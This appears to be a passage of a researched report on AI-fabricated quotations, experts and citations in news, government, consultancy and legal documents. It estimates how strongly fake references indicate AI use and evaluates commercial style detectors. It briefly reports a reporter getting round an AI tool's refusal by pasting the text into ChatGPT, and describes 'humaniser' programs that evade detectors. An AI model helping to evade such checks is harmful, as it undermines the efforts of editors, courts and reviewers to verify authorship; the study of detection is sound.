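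At least six outlets had already published Blanchard's work. In *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*, Tobitt (2025) describes searching for the people named in those pieces. A feature in the technology magazine Wired about couples who marry inside video games quoted a Chicago wedding officiant called Jessica Hu, but Tobitt found no such officiant. She also could not trace the streetwear designers in Cone Magazine or the experts in Index on Censorship. A feature on the news site SFGate described a "Kayla Reed" as a Disneyland influencer with over 100,000 followers, but the first person of that name in a Google search had 230 followers.

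Business Insider took down two personal essays within two and a half hours of Tobitt's query. Its editors then widened their review and removed 38 essays in all because of doubts about their authors. Index on Censorship, Cone, SFGate and the youth site Naked Politics also withdrew their articles.

Wired had removed its feature in May, two weeks after publication. Tobitt reported its managers' later explanation in *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'*. The writer could not supply the details that Wired's payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the article through two style detectors, and both rated it as probably human-written. Wired did not conclude that AI had made the story up until it had checked the details and written to the author again. It also admitted that the article had not been properly fact-checked.

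Blanchard did not answer Press Gazette's questions about AI, and the outlets never established who she was, so the evidence that she used a language model is indirect. Several editors thought her pitches read like chatbot output. In the most telling incident, a magazine editor turned her down and described a hypothetical source to show what the magazine wanted. Blanchard replied that she would interview that source. Someone pasting emails into a chatbot could easily send such a reply without noticing the mistake. The missing town and officiant prove that the stories were false, but not that a chatbot wrote them, since dishonest reporters invented interviewees long before chatbots existed.

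### Invented quotations in 2026

In several newsroom cases in 2026, established journalists attributed false quotations to real people. The journalists or their newspapers acknowledged the use of AI.

On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer whom an AI agent had apparently attacked in a post. According to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*, Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article attributed to him. Two days later, in its *Editor's Note* (2026), Ars Technica retracted the article and acknowledged that an AI tool had generated the quotations. The reporter, Benj Edwards, who covered AI, said he had tried an AI tool meant to extract exact passages from Shambaugh's blog. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He then mistook a paraphrase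 in his notes for Shambaugh's own words. Ars Technica dismissed him.

The *New York Times* made a similar mistake in April, when it published an invented quotation in which Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, called politicians who switch parties "turncoats". A reader called Iris questioned the quotation on Bluesky the day after publication, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The newspaper corrected the article on 1 May, more than two weeks later. In the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the newspaper explained that an AI tool had turned a summary of Poilievre's views into a quotation and that the reporter should have checked it.

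Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the newspaper group Mediahuis Ireland, published invented quotations on his blog about journalism. Menno van den Bos, a reporter at the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, which Vandermeersch had once edited, found quotations he could not verify in 15 of 53 posts. Vandermeersch admitted that he had summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Gemini and then written from the summaries. He had noticed invented quotations in two articles in late 2025 but had not corrected them. Mediahuis suspended him from a fellowship.

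A journalist at the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* used an AI tool to summarise what experts had said in an earlier article. The tool never received the article but returned invented material anyway. *Berlingske* cut seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist.

Ordinary editing does not reliably catch these errors. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) reported that 26 quotations in his own book did not hold up, even though the manuscript had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors can improve every sentence of a book without comparing its quotations with the originals. A quotation that a model has generated from a real document is also harder to doubt than an invented book, because it usually resembles what the person quoted thinks. Poilievre, for example, had argued that voters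 should be able to petition to remove politicians who change parties.

An invented quotation is also weaker evidence of AI use than an invented book, because people misquote each other from memory and bad notes. Without Edwards's account, an outsider could not have distinguished his paraphrase from a careless transcription.

### Invented experts and contributors

Some businesses invent experts to get their names into the news. In September 2026, *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) exposed "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", the resident expert of a company selling paint-by-numbers kits. News outlets had quoted her more than 30 times in a few months, on subjects from retirement to the best wall colour for calming a dog. She claimed to be an art therapist in Cyprus, but there was no sign of her practice online. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists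 with experts, removed her profile. Press Gazette had exposed a series of such experts in April 2025, and publishers removed or amended dozens of stories, according to Tobitt.

An organisation can easily tell when someone has invented a member of its staff. In a June 2026 post under Techdirt's *hallucinations* tag, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, listed five nonexistent people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted as EFF experts within two months. After the EFF tried to contact the site, the site quoted a fictitious executive director.

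Other outlets have published whole articles under false names. Tobitt's list includes these cases:

| Byline | Outlets | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria Goldiee (November 2025) | The Guardian, Dwell, Outrider and a Scottish law journal | A Toronto editor contacted people she had quoted, who denied speaking to her | All four removed her articles |
| An unnamed columnist (April 2026) | Mississippi Free Press | The name on the invoice did not match the byline | The editor removed the text |
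| An impostor using the name of the journalist Caroline Williams (September 2026) | Science | The real Williams warned editors online | Science removed the article |
| Daniel Robson (September 2026) | Ottawa Citizen, Montreal Gazette and others | The newspaper Türkiye Today examined a pitch, and its evidence fell apart | Several outlets removed his articles |
| Seven false names (October 2026) | About a dozen outlets, including Middle East Monitor | OpenAI investigated ChatGPT accounts that originated in Iran | OpenAI banned the accounts, and several outlets removed articles |

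The first four cases rest on what editors inferred from wording, photographs and false identities. In the Iranian case, OpenAI could see what its users had typed, which is much better evidence that they used a language model. OpenAI said the users had asked ChatGPT to review and refine long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and it linked these users to almost 100 published articles.

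An article may be machine-written without containing an invented source. *Science* found no specific errors in the article by the false Williams, and two of the article's quotations came from other writers' published stories. In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI for a column in the *Wall Street Journal*, and the *Financial Times* added a note that the economist Ricardo Hausmann had used AI to condense a column. Both men were giving their own opinions. The style detector Pangram rated Druckenmiller's column 100% AI and Hausmann's 79%, but a search for invented sources would have found none in either.

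### Government reports

On 22 May 2025 a commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. Kennedy praised its "gold-standard" science. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the report's more than 500 sources did not appear to exist.

For NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, Emily Kennard and Margaret Manto contacted the supposed authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes had not written the article on teenagers' anxiety that bore her name. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, checked the same reference for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and found no real article with that title, a DOI that did not work, and a different article at the cited place in *JAMA Pediatrics*. Two cited studies of drug advertising were missing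 from the contents pages of the journals named. The lung specialist Harold Farber denied writing a fourth cited study, on asthma drugs, though he had published similar research.

NOTUS counted seven invented works, while Tuquero counted four, plus three real articles whose findings the commission had misrepresented. NOTUS describes only four invented works in detail, so four is the safer figure. NOTUS also found other misrepresented sources. The commission cited one review as showing that therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review had not examined therapy. It cited another study as evidence about children's sleep, although the participants were college students.

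The *Washington Post* then went through all 522 footnotes, in a story that also ran in the Daily Herald as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. At least 37 footnotes appeared more than once, and at least 21 links were dead. Some web addresses contained "oaicite", a code that ChatGPT leaves in its output. The codes tie those links to ChatGPT but don't show who wrote the surrounding text.

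Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, spoke of "formatting issues", and a health department spokesman said that the report's substance was unchanged. But staff replaced the invented references and removed the link codes within hours. They also changed some of the claims, which correcting a misprinted reference would not have required. The original stated that doctors overprescribed drugs in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases, while the revised version mentions only "evidence of overprescription". Staff also replaced a claim that advertising led parents to make inappropriate requests for antidepressants with a milder one based on data from 1994 to 2001.

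Nobody in the administration admitted using AI. Leavitt referred the question to the health department, which did not reply to PolitiFact. A month earlier Andrew Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York, had faced similar criticism over a housing plan with a garbled reference, but in his case the use of ChatGPT was not disputed.

By May 2026, South Africa's government had withdrawn a national policy on artificial intelligence after fake citations came to light. Mike Masnick wrote on Techdirt that officials had used AI to write the policy. A month later, *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) listed five cases in which AI hallucinations had embarrassed governments.

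### Consultants' reports

Governments can also receive invented sources from the firms they hire. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers, which it published in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The *Australian Financial Review* reported the errors in August.

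In October the department posted a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the recommendations still stood, the same defence that the US health department had made, but in this case the disclosure settled whether AI had been used.

In 2026 GPTZero, the company that had scanned the NeurIPS papers, turned to reports that consultancies publish to advertise their expertise. In June, Hale (2026) wrote in *A major KPMG report on AI*, on the technology site TechRadar, that the accounting firm's report was full of AI hallucinations. In August GPTZero published findings on at least four reports that PwC Middle East had issued between 2024 and 2026. According to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*, the investigators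 found nonexistent works, wrong authors and dates, faulty web addresses and invented claims.

PwC told the *Financial Times* that it expected all staff to follow its quality controls for research, but did not explain how the false references had got past these controls. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding false references, but its investigators left out faulty references that might have been ordinary mistakes, so the published cases should be the clearer ones.

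Within a year, GPTZero had reported similar problems at Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the four largest accounting firms. The PwC reports were promotional, so no paying client could demand an explanation or a refund.

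## How strongly a fabricated reference points to AI

A fabricated reference is strong evidence of AI use only if people rarely produce one without a language model. The audits of published papers allow a rough estimate of how often they do. The estimate uses three quantities: s, the share of papers whose authors used a language model; b, the share of papers written without a language model that contain a fabricated reference; and r, the share of all papers that contain a fabricated reference.

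Papers written without AI make up 1 − s of the total, so those of them with a fabricated reference make up (1 − s) × b. Dividing this by r gives their share of the affected papers. In the remaining affected papers, the authors used AI:

chance of AI use, given a fabricated reference = 1 − (1 − s) × b/r

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports the rates from the *Lancet* audit. Suppose that the overall rate, r, is the audit's one paper in 277 for early 2026, that the rate for papers written without AI, b, is its one in 2,828 for 2023, and that 20% of papers were written with AI. Out of a million papers, about 3,610 would then contain a fabricated reference, 283 of them among the 800,000 written without AI and 3,327 among the 200,000 written with it. The chance that an affected paper was written with AI would therefore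 be about 92%.

The likelihood ratio expresses the same result without the starting guess about a particular paper. About 1.7% of papers written with AI contain a fabricated reference, against 0.035% of other papers, a ratio of about 47. Before anyone checks the references, the odds that a paper was written with AI are 1 to 4. A fabricated reference multiplies those odds by 47, to almost 12 to 1.

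A clean reference list, however, is very weak evidence that a paper was written without AI. A reference check rarely flags papers written without AI, but it also misses more than 98% of those written with it, so a paper that passes still has a 19.7% chance of AI use, down from 20% before the check. The true detection rate is probably higher than 1.7%, because the audit could not examine references without a PubMed identifier, but it would have to be many times higher for a clean list to lower the chance of AI use by much.

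### What the estimate depends on

The 20% is an assumption, since nobody knows how many authors use AI. Other values give these results with the same two rates:

| Assumed share of papers written with AI | Chance of AI use, given a fabricated reference | Likelihood ratio | Share of AI-assisted papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 185 | 6.5% |
| 20% | 92% | 47 | 1.7% |
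| 50% | 95% | 19 | 0.7% |
| 80% | 98% | 13 | 0.4% |

The chance hardly moves when s changes, because the formula always attributes every affected paper above the 2023 rate to AI. The likelihood ratio changes much more, because s, the assumed share, determines how many papers that excess is spread over. The figure of 47 comes from the guess about s, and nobody has measured it.

The result therefore depends mostly on b, the rate of papers with false references among authors who do not use AI. For the chance to fall to 50% with s at 20%, b would have to be more than six times as high in 2026 as the overall rate was in 2023. It is hard to see why unaided authors would become so much more careless in two years. But growth in fraud that did not involve AI, which Topaz and colleagues could not rule out, would also raise r.

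The 92% estimate could be too low or too high. Some authors already used ChatGPT in 2023, so the 2023 rate overstates unaided human error, which pushes the chance above 92%. If half of the affected papers from 2023 involved AI, the chance would be 96%. But gaps in the databases for recent works may have inflated r. If they had doubled it, the chance would be 84%.

Of the flagged references, 9% were probably not fabricated. If these were spread evenly over affected papers, false alarms alone would affect about one paper in 3,100 in early 2026, nearly as high as the total rate for 2023. Much of the supposed human baseline may therefore be the program's mistakes. A flagged reference is better evidence than the formula implies if someone has confirmed by hand that the work does not exist, while an unconfirmed flag is weaker.

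Other audits show that the result depends a lot on how a false reference is defined. With the rates that Sakai and colleagues found at language-technology conferences, 0.28% in 2024 as b and 2.59% in 2025 as r, the chance is about 91%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that Xu and colleagues, using a looser test, found invalid references in 1.07% of papers, with a rise of 80.9% in 2025. The same formula then gives only 56%, and a likelihood ratio of 5. These figures are lower partly because the earlier rate already included AI use, and probably also because a looser test counts many errors that people often make without AI, which are not strong evidence of AI use.

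Hand-checked data suggest that unaided authors rarely cite works that do not exist. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 464 suspect references in computing education papers and confirmed 30, in 14 papers, as fabricated or containing invented details. All of them were in the most recent part of the collection. At SIGCSE TS, the field's main conference, the number of confirmed cases rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. The conservative criteria may have missed human inventions that looked like simple mistakes, but if older papers had contained many of these, at least a few would probably have been confirmed.

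### Three disputed court filings

Court filings have no published baseline rate, so the same calculation is not possible for them. But judges can question the people responsible, and in three recent cases the lawyers denied using AI.

In *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group*, a wrongful dismissal suit in New Jersey, the plaintiff's brief attributed quotations to the wrong cases and relied on decisions that had not been good law for decades. Above the Law's *It's Not An AI Hallucination — It's Lazy Editing Of A Human Paralegal* reports that the judge, Evelyn Padin, spent months investigating, with conflicting sworn statements and a hearing, and concluded that nobody had used generative AI. A paralegal had written much of the brief, and a lawyer at the firm told her that it needed citations from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. She kept the quotations she had from other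 courts and attributed them to Third Circuit cases.

Earlier drafts settled the matter because they contained the same quotations without the false attributions. *GRSM Team Prevails on Sanctions Motion in New Jersey Wrongful Termination Case*, by Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, the law firm on the winning side, also describes conflicting explanations from the lawyer, the paralegal and the former colleague. The errors in *Gutierrez* were misrepresented sources, and people have always misrepresented sources. The account mentions no invented cases, so even before the hearing the brief was weaker evidence of AI than the filings in *Mata*.

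*Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual Personal Insurance Company* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, is a harder case. The insurer's lawyer, Ellen Brooke, filed a first brief with two citations that led to unrelated cases. One of the cases she meant was real and attached to the brief, but the judge, John Ross, called the other "completely fictitious". The brief cited the real case in the format for published Missouri appeals, while its correct citation was in the format for unpublished federal decisions, and the two formats are hard to confuse. Ross gave her one warning.

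Brooke's second brief had two more wrong citations, a paraphrase presented as a quotation, and what Ross considered distorted accounts of three cases and three sections of a legal handbook. Brooke blamed typing errors and an illness that affected her sight. According to the extract in Charlotin's database, Ross wrote in October 2025 that this explanation was "simply not credible" because whole names, dates and courts were wrong.

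At a hearing six days later, Brooke explained that she reused sections of old briefs and had programmed keys to insert cases she often cited. She handed over her Westlaw search history, and her firm presented records of two technical audits that had both found human error. She could also discuss the real cases in detail. The opposing lawyer still thought AI was the more logical explanation. In November, Ross found that the cause was "egregious human error and not AI".

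His finding deserves weight because he at first disbelieved her and changed his mind after seeing records. But the firm carried out the audits itself, and an audit of office computers would not normally cover a phone or a home laptop. Ross also wrote that he did not understand how templates and programmed keys could produce completely wrong citations. Nobody explained in court where the fictitious case had come from.

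There were no such records in *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026. A lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal cited two fictitious cases. She admitted that they did not exist and that she had not checked enough, but could not say how they got into the brief. According to Newsroom America, she said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide where the citations came from.

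Her denial covers the writing of the section, so it could be entirely true even if the cases came from a chatbot or an AI search summary. A denial is also not strong evidence in itself. Greg Lake, for example, admitted using AI after *Prososki v. Regan*, having earlier denied it. The research company Axis Intelligence still listed *State v. Smith* among 48 documented AI incidents, with generative AI as the system involved, although its own rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin.

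### Other ways a false reference gets into a text

Invented references are much older than language models. In 2017 the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing described a nonexistent article, "The art of writing a scientific article", credited to van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, that almost 400 papers had cited. The publisher Elsevier had made it up as a sample to show authors how to format references, and many authors evidently left it in their lists. Fraud is another old source. According to *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, commercial paper mills have produced fictitious texts since the 1960s, often with wholly invented references.

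A publication date before ChatGPT's release is good evidence that a person made the mistake, but only if the date is reliable. For *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) collected 500 papers containing apparent chatbot text, 6.8% of which had publication dates before 2022. He included such papers unless a reputable index confirmed the date, because unscrupulous publishers can falsify it.

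Authors also copy false references from other papers, or from Google Scholar, without opening the work. A model invented the reference in these cases, but the person citing it may never have used one. Copying weakens the calculation because it raises the rate of false references among authors who do not use AI, and it gets easier as more invented works circulate. If copying had doubled that rate since 2023, the chance of AI use would fall from 92% to 84%, and if it had quadrupled the rate, to 69%.

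In other cases someone else used the AI. The federal appeals ruling in *McCarthy v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration* (Chung, 2026) dealt with a lawyer whose brief contained authorities that a non-lawyer had summarised for him. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Scolds Atty For Using Client's AI Hallucinations*, that person was his client, who had used AI for the research, and the lawyer put the results into his briefs unchecked. The same can happen with a co-author, a student or a research assistant. A false reference in a paper with ten authors does not show which of them used the model, or whether the others knew.

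An author may also use a model only to format the references, as the NeurIPS board suggested. The resulting errors usually look more like corrupted references than invented ones, because the author has supplied some of the correct details. But fabricated references may appear even when the author gives a chatbot real works. In *United States v. Czartorski*, a federal case in Kentucky, a lawyer said he had found relevant cases himself, pasted them into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight the favourable arguments. Charlotin's entry records three fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones.

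The 92% is therefore the chance that AI was used at all, even if only for the bibliography. The chance that a model wrote the text is lower, and it can't be estimated from the reference audits. The only available guess for a set of affected papers is GPTZero's, which is that a model wrote the text in about half of those at NeurIPS.

### Evidence that strengthens the case

Leftover chatbot phrases are the best evidence of AI use in the text itself. Glynn, a librarian at the University of Louisville, found his 500 examples by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "as an AI language model" and then reading each result to rule out innocent uses. In 55.2% of the papers the chatbot referred to itself in the first person, in 49.0% it mentioned the limits or last update of its training data, and 31.8% contained the phrase "Certainly, here". One paper on lithium batteries, which the journal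 later retracted, opened with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic".

These percentages describe papers that Glynn found by searching for such phrases, so they do not show how common residue is. Authors who delete the chatbot's opening line leave no trace of this kind. But a sentence offering the reader a possible introduction has hardly any innocent explanation, and it links the adjoining passage to a chatbot. It does not show where the rest of the paper came from, and it is not evidence about the references. In a paper on a cholesterol treatment for COVID-19, the phrase "As of my last knowledge update" introduces a claim about clinical evidence, which gives readers good reason to doubt that claim in particular.

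Chatbot residue in a web address, like the "oaicite" codes in the MAHA report, proves that a chatbot supplied the link, whereas a fabricated reference only suggests it. The residue doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote any of the prose.

Several machine-made errors in one reference list are much stronger evidence of AI authorship than one. In İlter's audit, all 13 fabricated references were in four of the 50 surveys, and two surveys had 11 of them. One of these two also had the most references with wrong details, and the other had the most partial matches. The same two invented co-authors are credited with a real paper about code and a translation paper that does not exist, which someone mistyping entries would not produce. Another reference lists its author as "The AI Guy".

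The likelihood ratios of several fabricated references can be multiplied only if the errors arose separately. For two references, multiplying would raise the odds by 47 × 47, or more than 2,000. This would overstate the evidence when the errors share a source, since an author can get seven false references by pasting one chatbot answer into a bibliography. The extra references mainly rule out a faulty search or a single copied entry. They also suggest that the author took much of the list from a model, but not that the model wrote the prose.

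Drafts and logs can show when a false reference entered a document and who put it there. They cleared the paralegal in *Gutierrez* of using AI, and the chat history in *Mata* proved that ChatGPT had invented the cases. Chat histories are the most informative because they show whether the user asked for sources, editing or whole paragraphs. A missing chat history is weak evidence of innocence, because users can delete chats or use an account they haven't disclosed.

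Judges sometimes rely on how a document looks. According to Charlotin, the court in *Mattson & Dostal v. Rosebud Electric Cooperative*, a South Dakota case, noted that a brief with an invented case and false quotations also had formatting that suggested generative AI. A person can easily produce headings and bullet points, so formatting adds little to the evidence from the invented case.

An admission usually settles whether AI was used, but only for the part of the work it covers. The lawyer in *Czartorski* admitted that ChatGPT had worked on his list of cases, which leaves open whether it also drafted the brief. Lake admitted that AI had written his brief. People have reasons to admit as little as possible, as Schwartz did when he said that ChatGPT had only supplemented his research. In principle, someone who deliberately invented a source could also blame a chatbot, because carelessness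 looks better than fraud. An admission is most convincing when a chat log or the publisher's inquiry supports it.

### Why the origin does not change a lawyer's duty

Judges often leave open where false citations came from because they can decide whether the lawyer broke the rules without knowing. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, as far as a reasonable inquiry can show. Ross explained in *Gittemeier* that this standard is objective and does not require bad faith. A lawyer who looked nothing up has not made that inquiry, whether the case came from a chatbot, a paralegal or a faulty template. Ross found that Brooke had not used AI, but still ordered her to pay $1,000 and the insurer's side to cover the costs of the errors.

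Padin reached the same conclusion in *Gutierrez*. She wrote that the lawyer who files a brief must make sure it is accurate, "regardless of whether it was a person or a large language model" that made the errors. The lawyer in the case, Geoffrey Mott, had read only the first draft. Padin penalised him and ordered him to take courses on ethics and AI, although no AI was involved, because he had said repeatedly at the hearing that he was unfamiliar with it. The Nebraska Supreme Court took the same view in *Prososki*.

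The rule also covers lawyers who did not know about the AI use. The judges in *McCarthy* reprimanded the lawyer because he had not checked the research he relied on. They did not object to relying on AI or on other people's research "with proper supervision and vetting", according to Stevens & Lee's *AI Hallucination Reaches the Third Circuit*. One of the three judges, Jane Roth, wanted a harsher penalty and rejected the idea that ignorance could protect a lawyer.

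There are also practical reasons for the rule. The opponent and the court waste time looking for a nonexistent case wherever the citation came from. Checking a citation takes a lawyer minutes, but tracing one to its source took Padin months. If the duty depended on the citation's origin, a lawyer could also escape it by deleting a chat.

The origin of a false citation matters again once a lawyer lies about it. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that on 24 November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, for dishonesty about four AI-invented cases and for other violations, including neglect of her clients' affairs. Lying about the origin also mattered in Mott's case, which involved no AI. He and the paralegal first swore that the former colleague had inserted the false citations, and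 Padin wrote that he might have avoided a fine if he had given a full account when she first asked.

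## Comparison with detectors that judge writing style

A reference check reveals AI use only if the text still contains a false reference, as about 1.7% of papers written with AI do, according to an estimate from the *Lancet* audit. Style detectors examine the wording instead, so they can return a result for any text that is long enough. The best detectors catch far more machine-written text than reference checks do, but someone accused because of a score has no simple way to show that it is wrong.

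### How style detectors work

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text's wording is. The detector runs the text through a language model, which gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and combines the results:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Language models write by choosing likely tokens, so their text tends to have low perplexity. But Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that people write predictable prose too, especially in technical fields or in a second language.

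Other detectors compare several such measures. Binoculars, a free program, compares the probabilities that two related language models give to the same text, and needs no training on examples of human and machine writing. To build a classifier, developers train a neural network on large collections of human and machine texts until it can tell them apart, without specifying which features it should use.

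Pangram, a leading commercial detector, is a classifier. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that Pangram's training set pairs human texts with closely matched machine texts, which should stop the network from relying on differences in subject. The paper also describes GPTZero's detector as a neural classifier, but the research group Epoch AI says that GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much it varies across the text. GPTZero does not publish its model, so outsiders cannot easily check which description is correct.

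### What a score means

Schnell explains that a result of "98% AI" could mean a 98% chance that a machine wrote the text, the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a raw score that the software has converted to a percentage. Most people would assume the first.

Pangram's score is the share of a text that lies in passages it flags. NeurIPS (2026), describing how it screened papers, explains that the program splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window to which it gives more than a 75% probability of containing AI text. A score of 100% means that it flagged every window, not that a model wrote every word. The score also depends on window size. Ten papers that the organisers had ChatGPT write all scored 100% with the standard windows, but averaged 61.8% with windows of about 50 words.

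Some detectors also return a "mixed" verdict, which is less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero very rarely labeled these essays "AI", but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts.

Even a perfect detector would make mistakes if people and models sometimes write the same things. Schnell shows that when human and machine texts are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

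R = ½ · (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of writing are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no text that both could produce). If TV were 0.9, the best possible detector would misjudge 5% of texts. Longer texts usually contain more evidence, which is one reason why detectors do worse on short ones.

### How accurate the commercial detectors are

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, August 2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and on counterparts to each passage written by four language models. With a cut-off score of 0.5 for every detector, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model, and GPTZero between 0.3% and 2.9%.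 Originality.ai missed 37.3% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. An older free classifier, trained on GPT-2 output, flagged 95% of the human passages.

Epoch AI ran a harder test with the detector versions available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Epoch AI also had three newer models write passages. The detectors caught nearly all the passages written from a short, plain prompt. When the models were given five passages by one author and asked to write a new piece in the same style, Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For imitations of scientific writing, the detectors missed between 24% and 29%.

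Pangram also rarely flags human writing in larger samples. Its newest version, Pangram 4, flagged two of 20,100 web pages from an early control period, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). Pangram 4 caught only about 71% of AI texts in languages other than English.

Detectors can still disagree about a particular text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 news articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled as AI and GPTZero as human. Nobody knows whether people or AI wrote the articles, so the comparison does not show which detector was wrong.

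### Short, edited and reworded texts

Detectors are less accurate on very short passages. Jabarian and Imas found that, on texts of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human passages and GPTZero up to 3.3%, depending on the genre. GPTZero missed 20% of Gemini's short restaurant reviews, and Pangram missed 6.7%. The study had only 160 short passages per model in total, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

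Edited text is harder to judge because a person and a model both wrote it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each of 642 published abstracts in three ways. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original from 2013 to 2015. When the model only polished an existing abstract, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the polished versions and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. When the model wrote a new abstract from the article itself, Pangram flagged about 97% and GPTZero about 85%.

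Karr and colleagues see the flags on polished abstracts as a danger to honest authors, whose ideas may all be their own. But their prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. NeurIPS tried lighter edits, such as proofreading, on ten passages of about 100 words, and Pangram flagged none of them. Pangram therefore seems to respond to how much of the wording a model has replaced. A flag on a polished abstract is correct as a sign that a machine supplied the wording, but wrong if taken to mean that the author didn't do the work.

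Authors can avoid detection with "humanisers", programs that reword AI text to pass as human. Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero missed about half or more of the texts in most genres after the humaniser StealthGPT had reworded them, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. A year later, Karr and colleagues used a different humaniser, Undetectable AI, and both detectors missed more than 96% of the reworded texts. This suggests that a detector's results on one humaniser are poor predictors of its results on another. An author who hides AI use with such a program is much less likely to be flagged than one who openly uses a model to polish a draft.

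### Newer models

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how well detectors work on text from new models. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in the journal *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. Each model reduced the abstract to a list of key points, then wrote a new abstract from the list.

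They trained their own classifiers on the rewritten abstracts and set them to flag 1% of human-written ones. A classifier that had seen examples from the model under test typically caught 99.9% of its rewrites. Classifiers that had seen only the same company's earlier models usually still caught more than 85%, but they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. Both models' vocabulary differed sharply from that of their predecessors. Detection could hold up through several releases and then drop sharply with the next, so a classifier's age was a poor guide to how well it would work.

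A single classifier trained on a mixture of rewrites from all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 separate classifiers and flagging any abstract that at least one of them flagged caught nearly all the rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts.

Nakajima and Mizuno then sent 5,000 human abstracts to Pangram, which flagged one. Of 400 rewrites by each model, it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. It missed 45.2% of the rewrites in the health sciences, compared with 26.5% in the social sciences. These miss rates are far higher than those in the 2025 test, probably because the texts were scientific abstracts that kept the content of a human original. At the end of September 2026, Pangram retired the version they tested, so these results do not show how well Pangram 4 handles Muse-Glimmer.

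### Writers in a second language

A 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell summarises, gave style detectors a reputation for unfairness. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and all seven flagged the same 18. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%.

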